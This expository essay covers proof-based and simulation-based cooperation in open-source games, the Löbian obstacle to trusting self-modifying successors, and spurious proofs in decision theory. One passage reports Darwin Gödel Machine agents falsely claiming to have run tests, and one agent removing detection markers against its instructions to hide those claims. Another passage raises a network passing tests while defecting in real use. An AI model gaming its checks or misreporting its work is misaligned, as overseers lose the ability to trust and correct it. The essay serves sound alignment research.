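| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each program plays all four once, PrudentBot gets 8 points, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. This doesn't make PrudentBot the best possible program, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues mention TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. They thought nobody should expect to meet TrollBot in practice.

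### Limiting the length of the proofs

No computer can run FairBot as written, because before it defects it has to establish that no proof of any length exists, and no finite search can do that. Barasz and colleagues mostly treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than running programs. They said that versions with limited proofs would behave the same way, since logicians already knew of bounded variants of Löb's theorem, but they left readers to construct those versions. According to MIRI, some readers objected to the infinite methods and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations.

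Critch answered them with a bounded version of Löb's theorem, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). He considered a program, FairBot_k, that checks every string of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates.

The original argument doesn't apply directly to FairBot_k, because the argument's steps make the proofs longer. Joining a proof of P to a proof of "if P then Q" gives a proof of Q that is longer than either. A proof that P has a k-character proof may itself need more than k characters. The final proof of cooperation could therefore be too long for either program to find.

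Critch dealt with this by making a claim about all values of k at once. Write P(k) for "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself". His theorem is roughly this:

> Suppose PA proves, for every k above some number, that if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k) is true. If f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, then PA proves P(k) for every k above some possibly larger number.

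The logarithm comes from writing out k. The main argument has a fixed length because k is a variable in it. A proof for a particular limit must also include that number, and the number of digits grows only as the logarithm of k. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main argument takes 10,000 characters and each digit of k adds 500. With a limit of 10,000, the proof needs 12,500 characters and doesn't fit. With a limit of 100,000, it needs 13,000 and fits easily.

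For FairBot_k, f(k) is k, which grows faster than log k, so two copies cooperate once the limit k is high enough. Critch extended this result to programs written by different people, as long as each program allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

But his theorem shows only that a high enough limit exists and doesn't give its value. Even if 13,000 characters were enough, an alphabet of 20 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁰⁰ strings of that length. A cleverer search could find the proof of cooperation much sooner, as Slepnev did, but FairBot_k would still have to check every string before it could defect against DefectBot. Stopping the search early would change what a failed search means, so we would have to show again that two copies cooperate. Critch's theorem therefore removes the assumption of infinite computing power, but the program is still far too slow to run in practice.

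### When limited searches give unexpected results

PrudentBot raises a further difficulty, because it has to prove that its opponent's search fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the failure of a limited search is always provable in principle, but the proof may not fit within the same limit. For example, PA can check every string of up to k characters to prove that FairBot_k finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but a record of that check is far longer than k. PA+1 has a shorter proof, which uses PA's consistency to show that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists at any length. PrudentBot needed the extra axiom in the unlimited game to have any proof at all, whereas here it needs the axiom to keep the proof short.

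Limited programs can also behave in ways that their descriptions don't suggest. CupodBot, which is FairBot_k with the two actions exchanged, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with a high enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot_k. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, so a bounded version of Löb's theorem yields a proof of mutual defection.

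Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when FairBot_k meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled it with a short argument for a particular proof system. Neither program refers to the payoffs, and the proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. This holds for every limit k.

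Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their results in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In doing so, they refuted one of the examples Critch and his co-authors had given, so even researchers who specialise in these games can evidently get the outcomes wrong. Critch himself thinks results like his matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive open-source games can be.

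FairBots cooperate with each other because they search for proofs of cooperation, not because transparent programs generally tend to cooperate. If a designer makes them search for proofs of defection instead, the same theorem implies that they defect.

### Simulating the opponent instead

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. Two programs that always did this would run each other without end, so Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates without looking:

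```
def GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies play each other. Each run has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and a 95% chance of starting another run. The chance that the chain of runs is still going after 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it goes on forever is zero. On average it contains 1/0.05 = 20 runs. The last run returns C and each earlier run copies that answer, so both programs always cooperate.

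GroundedFairBot can be exploited, but only slightly. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot gets 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1 points on average. A cooperator would have got 2, so switching to DefectBot gains a player nothing. More generally, a player gains 1 point from each extra defection, but GroundedFairBot copies that defection with probability 1 − ε, so the player loses 2(1 − ε) points on average. Defecting more often therefore brings no net gain as long as ε is at most one half.

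*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares this program with FairBot and other programs that search for proofs. GroundedFairBot and FairBot can cooperate with each other. If FairBot proves that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and GroundedFairBot then cooperates whether or not it simulates FairBot. A proof that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate would therefore make its cooperation certain, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

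With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calculates that if each of three players simulates both of the others, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, where ε is the probability that a program cooperates without simulating. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the tenth round alone would have about 600 simulations. Raising ε to one half would stop the growth, but the programs would then cooperate without simulating half the time.

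For two players, GroundedFairBot achieves nearly everything FairBot does, without any theorem proving and with only about 20 runs. This is strong evidence that transparent programs can cooperate without proofs, although cooperation still requires the opponent to behave in the simulation exactly as it will in the real game.

### Reading code by judgement

FairBot gets exact information about its opponent by proof, and GroundedFairBot gets it by running the opponent's code. Most real agents would have to read an opponent's code or rules and form an opinion.

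Cooperation may not require exact predictions. Suppose a program cooperates when it predicts that its opponent will, and it recognises 90% of cooperators but mistakes 10% of defectors for cooperators. Against this program, a cooperator gets 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points on average and a defector gets 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so a cooperator still does better. If the program's accuracy falls to 75% for both kinds of opponent, each gets 1.5 and the advantage disappears.

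Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models read strategies written as code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. They also removed the comments and replaced the class names so that the models couldn't guess from them. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

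These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The question was also much easier than FairBot's. The library programs ignore an opponent's source code, so a model could answer by tracing ten rounds, without reasoning about a program that was reasoning about it. The programs also weren't written to mislead the model. An opponent who knows which code fools the model can submit that code, and an average error rate of 10% then gives no protection.

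Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read the opponent's source code. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected; if only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

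The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not score much higher than them. The researchers used the average scores to model a population in which successful types of agent become more common. Populations of cooperative agents were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so were populations of deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

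This is weak evidence for cooperation through transparency, because the Prisoner's Dilemma here lasted ten rounds. A program can cooperate first and then copy its opponent's last move without reading any code. The agents' programs shifted towards strategies like this, using the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. To isolate the effect of transparency, researchers would need to run the same experiment with a single round, or compare it with a version in which nobody could see the code.

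### FairBot in plain English

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a short document in English rather than code. One player starts with 60 and either splits it equally with the other or keeps it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

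The winner, Mirror, scored 59.06 points. It shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, which is FairBot's rule stated in words. A strategy called Cooperation coalition came just behind with 59.01. Like PrudentBot, it refuses to share with players who share unconditionally. It would have won but for a strategy called Chivalry, which treats every player as that player would treat someone who always shares, and so punished Cooperation coalition for taking advantage of such players. Chivalry also penalises PrudentBot's kind of opportunism, and it is a much more natural strategy than TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues were probably right to say nobody will meet. Always sharing earned 48.08 points and always taking 40.43.

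The payoffs made conditional sharing attractive. Glass scored an amount v as ln(1 + v) points, so a player lost 0.68 points by sharing and gained 3.43, about five times as much, by receiving a share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains only twice as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies took part.

When Glass had two other models judge the same pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the judge's 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched 78. This shows that models interpret the documents similarly, but not that they would follow such strategies when choosing for themselves, since the judge had no stake in the outcome.

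Two Mirrors raise the same puzzle as two FairBots, because "both share" and "both take" each satisfy their instructions. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will share, but nothing in Mirror's text determines what two Mirrors will do. The judge chose sharing, but a different judge could read the same text correctly and choose taking. Glass accepts that the choice reflects the judge rather than the strategy.

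Glass argues that judgement makes up for this by being more flexible, because proof-based cooperation fails when two programs behave alike but are written differently. That is true of CliqueBot, but not of FairBot, which cooperates with differently written versions of itself. Glass's practical objection to proof is stronger. He recounts a 2013 tournament of arbitrary programs that could read each other's source code, where attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

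### What a trained network can show its opponents

Conditional cooperation therefore doesn't depend on unlimited computing power or on proof. It probably doesn't depend on exact reasoning either, although the experiments with language models are not yet good tests of this. Proof adds a guarantee. FairBot cannot be exploited if PA is sound, and a theorem shows that it cooperates with a copy of itself. GroundedFairBot, by contrast, accepts a small risk, and Mirror relies on its interpreter.

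All of these agents need opponents that can see what they will do. Duclaux and colleagues model what happens when a program receives only partial information about its opponent. If each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but gives the opponent the same information, a player can replace a cooperative program with a defecting one without changing the opponent's response. The pure-strategy equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

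An AI company that lets outsiders question its network but not see inside it may be unable to show them that the network will cooperate. Suppose they test it on 1,000 scenarios and it cooperates every time. If the network can tell a test from a real interaction, it could pass all 1,000 tests and still defect in a real interaction, so the tests would give nobody a reason to cooperate with it.

Publishing the weights would reveal any such substitution, but it wouldn't let an opponent understand the network. Nobody can yet tell what a network will do by reading its billions of weights, the way one can by reading FairBot's few lines of code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give this opacity as a reason for having networks submit programs instead.

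An opponent with the weights could still run a copy of the network, which is all GroundedFairBot requires. But the copy would have to face the same situation as the original, including the chance to simulate the opponent, and be unable to tell that it is a copy. The opponent would also need to know that the published weights are the ones in use. Nobody in these experiments tried this with trained networks.

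If a network instead writes a short program and lets that program choose, the opponent can read the program, and GroundedFairBot would be short enough to write today. But the program commits the network only in the game it plays, and the opponent can't learn from it what the network will do when it chooses for itself.

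## Is distrust of successors a problem for reasoners in general?

A network that writes a short program to play a game for it has built a successor, but one so simple that the network can work out everything it will do. An agent can't check a successor more capable than itself this way, because if it could predict every decision the successor would make, it could make those decisions itself. The agent has to approve the successor on general grounds, such as that the successor shares its goals and reasons reliably.

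A proof-based agent cannot prove that a successor reasons reliably, even if the successor is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors like itself, which in turn approve successors like themselves.

The problem can arise even if an agent never rewrites its code, because the successor may be the same agent tomorrow, after it has learned something. An agent that can't trust its own later decisions has no good reason to keep itself running, or to study a map before a journey, since the map helps only if the agent will use it sensibly.

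### Deriving the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. One part, which nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. The other part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default.

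We can approve of this agent without knowing what it will do, because it either takes the default or does something that it has proved to be at least as good. Now suppose the agent is considering a successor with the same design, and both use PA. Write G(a) for "action a is at least as good as the default". The parent would like to reason about the successor as we reasoned about the parent:

1. The successor takes an action a other than the default only if it has a PA proof of G(a). The parent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
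2. If PA proves G(a), then G(a) is true. In symbols, □G(a) → G(a).
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is at least as good as the default.

The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs PA to prove line 2 for every action. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □G(a) → G(a) only if it also proves G(a). The parent could therefore complete the argument only if PA proved that every available action, including burning down the building, is at least as good as doing nothing. If PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove this, so the parent cannot use this argument to approve the successor.

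Suppose a designer adds line 2 as an axiom to a system that applies the axiom to its own theorems. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that burning down the building is acceptable. If the axiom covers every sentence, not just those about actions, the system also proves 0 = 1.

The parent can still check any particular proof the successor hands over. It can also approve some changes without trusting the successor's proofs. For example, to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, the parent can prove directly that both return the same list. The difficulty comes with the changes that would make the successor more capable, because they will lead it to prove things the parent hasn't proved and to act on them before the parent can check.

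### Why the agent can't assume its own consistency

A reader of LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem suggested that, although the first agent can't prove that its successor's deductions are reliable, it can perhaps prove "if my own deductions are reliable, then so are my successor's". The reader asked whether that was enough for all practical purposes, since proving one's own reliability amounts to proving that one isn't insane.

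LaVictoire replied that an agent acting on this assumption would in effect be using an inconsistent system. To see why, let S be PA plus the axiom "S is consistent", which the diagonal lemma allows us to write. S proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it also proves a contradiction. An agent that used S could prove that any action was the best one.

Another participant thought the reader had meant something more modest. The agent would keep PA as it is, and act when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then this action is good". The reader confirmed this. The rule avoids the contradiction, but it is equivalent to acting on the theorems of PA+1, the system PrudentBot uses. A successor with the same rule will also act on the theorems of PA+1, and the consistency of PA doesn't guarantee that those are true. The parent would have to assume something stronger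 to trust the successor, and if the successor assumed the same thing, the parent would again have to assume more.

### A chain of weaker systems

The obstacle disappears if the successor uses a weaker system than its parent. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains it as an axiom. (Fallenstein and Soares start from a much stronger system than PA, but the chain works in the same way.)

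The agent can then rewrite itself only seven times. Its last descendant uses T₀ and cannot justify another successor by this argument. The descendants also lose mathematical knowledge. One example involves sequences that start from any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Every such sequence eventually reaches 0, although the one starting from 4 takes more than 10 to the power of 100 million steps. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. T₁ can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each starting number and that whatever PA proves is true. The last descendant therefore cannot prove something that its ancestors could.

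One of the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers suggested this kind of workaround, pointing out that an agent could add enough of these axioms to allow any finite number of generations. Soares granted that this helps "in a sense" but didn't think it addressed the underlying problem. The reviewer also suggested dividing the agent into modules and letting it improve some of them as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares said MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help.

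### A chain that never ends

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to continue the chain forever without making the systems weaker than PA. Their first idea was an endless list of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, …, each consisting of PA plus the axiom that whatever the next system proves is true. No system in the list refers to itself, so Löb's theorem might seem not to apply.

It does, because the systems are identical except for their numbering. S₀ can prove that raising every index in an S₀ proof by one gives an S₁ proof. S₀ also has the axiom that whatever S₁ proves is true, so it can prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, S₀ then proves 0 = 1.

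Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition to the axiom. Sₙ now has the axiom "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true". ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, is far stronger than PA. Assuming that ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and PA can prove it for any particular n by decoding the number. Each system can therefore remove the condition from its own axiom and rely on the next system. But the renumbering argument now works only if the condition holds for *all* n, which means that ZF is consistent, and PA can't prove that.

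An agent built on S₀ can approve successors indefinitely in this way, but it would also believe that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. S₀ can still carry out the renumbering argument under the assumption that ZF is consistent. This leads to a contradiction, so S₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

Fallenstein later improved on this with an infinite sequence of systems that prove only truths, as Fallenstein and Soares recount. Each system proves that the next is right whenever it proves that a computer-checkable condition holds at every time step. "The AI never destroys the world" is a claim of this form if a computer can check, for each t, whether the AI has destroyed the world by time t. "The AI eventually finishes the job" is not, because an AI that hasn't finished by a given time might still finish later.

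### Trusting a successor too much

A better logic may not be enough to remove the obstacle, because an agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons in the same way at every step and never presses the button.

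This argument requires only enough trust in a later self and does not involve proofs. It fails in a consistent system such as PA, because the agent can't prove that its later self's argument would be correct. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what protects such a system from the paradox. They add that a system by Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to get around the obstacle, has the paradox in almost the same form. This is the best evidence that part of the difficulty affects other kinds of reasoners.

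The procrastination paradox would be stronger evidence if it were harder to avoid. An agent that loses even 1% of the button's value with each delay has a reason to press it now, because it can get at most 99% by waiting one step. An agent that learns from experience can also avoid the paradox. After thirty days of waiting, it has seen thirty later selves fail to press the button, and it should stop expecting the next one to be different. The paradox affects only agents that trust their later selves unconditionally.

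### Christiano's objection

Christiano thought that a reasoner with ordinary judgement wouldn't need unconditional trust. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. When A considers whether to build an agent B, it can estimate how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity. If A's estimates aren't systematically too high or too low, it will give B's existence the right weight without needing a theorem about B's proofs.

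On this view, an agent should treat its own judgements roughly as it treats those of wise colleagues, as possibly strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. Christiano's example is the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that discovers it assigns the sentence 49% should change its mind and believe it. No agent can reasonably hold that everything it believes is true, but people don't hold this either, and trust themselves only as far as their record justifies.

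The Open Philanthropy Project adviser who shared Christiano's doubts still thought there was a real gap in our understanding of how to apply mathematical proof to such systems. The adviser also thought that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not engaged with the opposing argument.

Yudkowsky made the main argument for the other side, which was that even a small risk in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites. When he announced the paper on tiling agents, he explained that a proof has no such risk per step if its axioms are true. He expected something like mathematical reasoning to suit the changes that could corrupt an AI's goals, at least in the early stages, when those changes happen inside a computer chip, a highly predictable environment.

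Christiano answered that a system would improve through a few large changes rather than a long series of tiny ones, because ten improvements of 30% each make it almost 14 times as good (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8) and leave the earlier work obsolete. If each change carries an independent 1% risk of corrupting the system's goals, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving ten changes, compared with 37% for a hundred. He also thought that the risks were far from independent, and that a truly dangerous bug has to be unusual, since it must change the program's goals while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. He added that older versions of the system can watch the new one at work.

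He also considered the worry that an AI might lack some valid pattern of reasoning and design successors that lack it too. He was sceptical, because an AI that wants to make correct predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns produce them. He wrote that people developed the rules of logic by arguing over them and fitting them to the facts, and weren't simply born accepting them.

Christiano's argument works if we grant its starting point, that the agent estimates every quantity as well as we do. But such an agent already has good judgement about its successors. Our own judgement is untested here, because nobody has a record of predicting how an agent much more intelligent than any human will behave. Christiano concedes in his essay that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He thought these were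 good questions that called for different techniques from the ones MIRI was using.

By 2016 Soares agreed that the obstacle itself probably wouldn't trouble real systems, but he still thought it was worth studying. He told the reviewer who had proposed a finite chain that the symptoms are often easy to treat in isolation, and that MIRI was studying the symptom "for insight into the underlying ailment", the gap in the theory of self-reference. Saying that the obstacle can help researchers understand this gap is a weaker claim than saying that AI developers will one day have to overcome the obstacle.

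### What a logical inductor expects of its future beliefs

Logical inductors, whose beliefs are prices that no efficient trader can exploit, provide a precise version of the trust that Christiano described. Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about this trust, including that a sentence's price today is approximately the inductor's current expectation of its price on a chosen later day. If the expected price were higher, a trader could profit by buying now.

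Another theorem, which they call self-trust, concerns what the inductor believes about a sentence φ on the assumption that it will later be confident of φ. For any threshold p, and for large enough n, the beliefs on day n satisfy approximately

> probability that φ is true and its later price is above p ≥ p × probability that its later price is above p

Suppose the inductor gives a 40% chance that the price of φ will be above 90 cents on the later day. It must then give a chance of at least about 36% that φ is true and the price will be above 90 cents. So if it learned only that it would later be more than 90% confident of φ, it would now be at least about 90% confident too.

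This is close to what the parent needed in line 2, with high confidence in place of proof. Löb's theorem doesn't turn it into a contradiction, because the inequality is approximate and the threshold at p is slightly blurred. The threshold is blurred for the same reason that traders' orders must change continuously with prices, and the blurring makes sentences like Christiano's harmless.

The inductor's beliefs about consistency are similar. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor becomes almost certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in 2ⁿ symbols or fewer. The same holds if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other function that a computer can calculate, including ones that grow much faster. But PA neither proves nor disproves the claim that it has no such proof of *any* length, so the price of that claim never approaches $1. A logical inductor can therefore rely on PA in practice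 while remaining uncertain that PA is consistent, which is the one statement a proof-based agent would need to prove.

The Löbian obstacle fails the robustness test, since an agent that still needs to rely on its later judgement can do so when it reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. The proof-based model was only partly responsible for this discovery, because the self-trust theorem follows from a definition about betting rather than from a repair to the theorem prover.

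However, the theorem covers only part of what a parent wants to know. It describes only what an inductor believes, in the long run, about its own future beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a successor with a different design. It also doesn't cover goals, so a successor could have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue something its parent would hate.

### Demski's work on trust between agents

Demski has tried to extend the probabilistic approach from beliefs to decisions. He says he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and the solutions they require are less suspicious. In *Seeking collaborators*, he describes the problem more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. This includes people trusting AI systems, and AI systems leaving people free to correct them.

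In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they set out to prove that some probabilistic agents trust their later selves.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In the simpler version of their result, the agent chooses a plan for every situation at the start. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have included the modified behaviour in that plan. But the agent doesn't really trust a later self, because the plan leaves no later decisions to make.

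The harder version is about an agent that decides one situation at a time and doesn't know what it will choose in the others. Distrust can arise here because the agent's separate decisions are badly coordinated, which has nothing to do with logic. Suppose somebody asks the agent to choose between a red and a green button twice, and wipes its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is 80% likely to be red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. If it could rewrite itself to press green both times, it would get $10, so it would pay for the rewrite.

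Demski and colleagues assume such cases away and prove that the agent then has no reason to prefer an action that modifies itself. The other assumptions are strong too:

- The world must be fair, in the sense that it responds to how an agent behaves and not to how its code is written. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, violates this. An agent that meets CliqueBot has a reason to rewrite itself as CliqueBot.
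- Each self-modification may change what the agent does in only one situation, and may not force a further modification.
- The agent must know that it will follow its decision rule, though not which action the rule will select.
- When the agent considers its later choice, it must expect at least as much value as the best available action would bring.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it nearly violates the requirement that the agent shouldn't have to predict its successor.

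*Tiling Without Omniscience* loosens this assumption by allowing the agent's estimate to be slightly wrong. The error carries over to the result without growing. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most 0.02, for instance, then no self-modification can look more than 0.02 better than leaving itself alone. To trust itself completely, the agent would have to reduce the error to zero as it learns, for every modification it might consider, and nobody has shown that it would.

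Demski and colleagues hoped to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but found that it doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision theory. An updateless agent relies on what it would have committed to at the beginning, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The researchers present their theorems as sketches and call even the improved results they hope for "woefully unrealistic".

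The probabilistic approach has therefore removed the reason that Löb's theorem gave for distrust, but it hasn't provided a convincing reason for trust, because the agent's good opinion of its later decisions is still largely an assumption.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the searcher, but only after the searcher proves that the rewrite is useful according to a formal measure of future success.

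Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when it evaluates a successor that checks proofs in the same system. They also identify a second problem, which arises because the machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. An inconsistent proof system proves everything, including that the best possible action is best, so if the machine's system is inconsistent, carrying on might turn out extremely well by accident. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its system is consistent, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite.

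In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the code that lets the model read, edit and run files. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps versions that still work, even if they score worse than their parents, because later improvements may build on them.

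| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing faults in real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The Löbian obstacle didn't prevent these improvements, because nothing in the system required a proof. Companies that develop language models likewise judge each new model by training and testing it. So in practice, people can produce a long line of successors, each more capable than the last, without solving the problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed.

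But no agent in this experiment had to trust its successor. The researchers wrote the loop that selected agents, ran the tests and maintained the archive, and the agents couldn't change it. A bad modification did little harm, because the system could discard it. In addition, the scores measured programming ability, which an agent can improve without keeping the goals that its designers intended.

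A separate experiment by the same researchers shows why this matters. Their agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run, so the researchers had the system try to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the detector couldn't find the false claims.

Even honest tests give limited assurance. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so we can't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate from a clean record of that length. Such a record is good enough for a coding tool that people supervise and can replace, but it is much less reassuring if the failure is a corrupted goal, which later versions may inherit and conceal.

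Christiano's safeguards, such as having older versions watch newer ones, depend on overseers that can recognise a bad successor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the overseers were people, who found the missing markers by reading the agent's changes. If AI systems take over that work, people will need a reason to trust those systems to judge successors more capable than themselves, and a rise from 20% to 50% on a programming benchmark doesn't provide one.

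## Is faulty reasoning about untaken actions only a quirk of logic?

A proof-based agent can go wrong even if it never builds a successor, because a valid proof can lead it to choose the worse of two actions. In the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. Under some conditions it takes the $5, even though everything it has proved is true.

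### How the agent ends up with five dollars

The world program pays the agent whatever it takes:

```
def U():
    if A() == "five":
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent A() has access to this code and its own. As before, it searches for proofs about the value of each action, keeps the first value it proves for each, and takes the action with the highest proven value.

Let S be the sentence "if A() = five then U() = 5, and if A() = ten then U() = 0". The second half looks absurd, but PA can prove it if A searches in an unlucky order:

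1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. A then finds proofs of the two halves of S before any other result about either note, and records 5 for five and 0 for ten. (This is the assumption about search order.)
3. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes the five.
4. U pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
5. A does not take the ten, so the second half of S has a false premise and is vacuously true.
6. Therefore, if PA proves S, S is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, so PA proves □S → S.
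7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. A finds the proofs and takes the $5.

S is a true sentence about this agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their world, points out that the agent can't correct the error by thinking longer.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A must find these proofs first, and PA must also prove in advance that A would. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that this can't hold for every sentence like S. If it did, we could swap the roles of the two notes and prove that A takes the ten, which would contradict the first proof. An agent is therefore at risk of this faulty reasoning when it knows too much about the order of its own search.

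Searching through short proofs first doesn't always avoid the problem. In this example A takes the $10, because a few lines are enough to prove what each note pays. But suppose U runs a million-step calculation before paying out the $10. The natural proof about the $10 may have to follow that calculation, whereas the spurious proof doesn't need to, since it concerns an agent that never reaches the calculation. The spurious proof is then shorter, so A finds it first.

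Slepnev gave this warning in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where he also built the first concrete agent that fails in this way. His agent receives a proof from a separate program, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Slepnev made the program search only for a proof that the $5 action is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the program finds it. The proof passes the agent's check and the agent takes the $5, which shows that checking proofs for validity does not protect an agent from a badly chosen proof.

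### The repairs and what they cost

Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known repair. Before A compares any payoffs, it checks for each action whether PA proves that A won't take it. If it finds such a proof, A takes that action at once. This is called the chicken rule because the agent is "playing chicken with the universe", as in the game where two drivers race towards each other.

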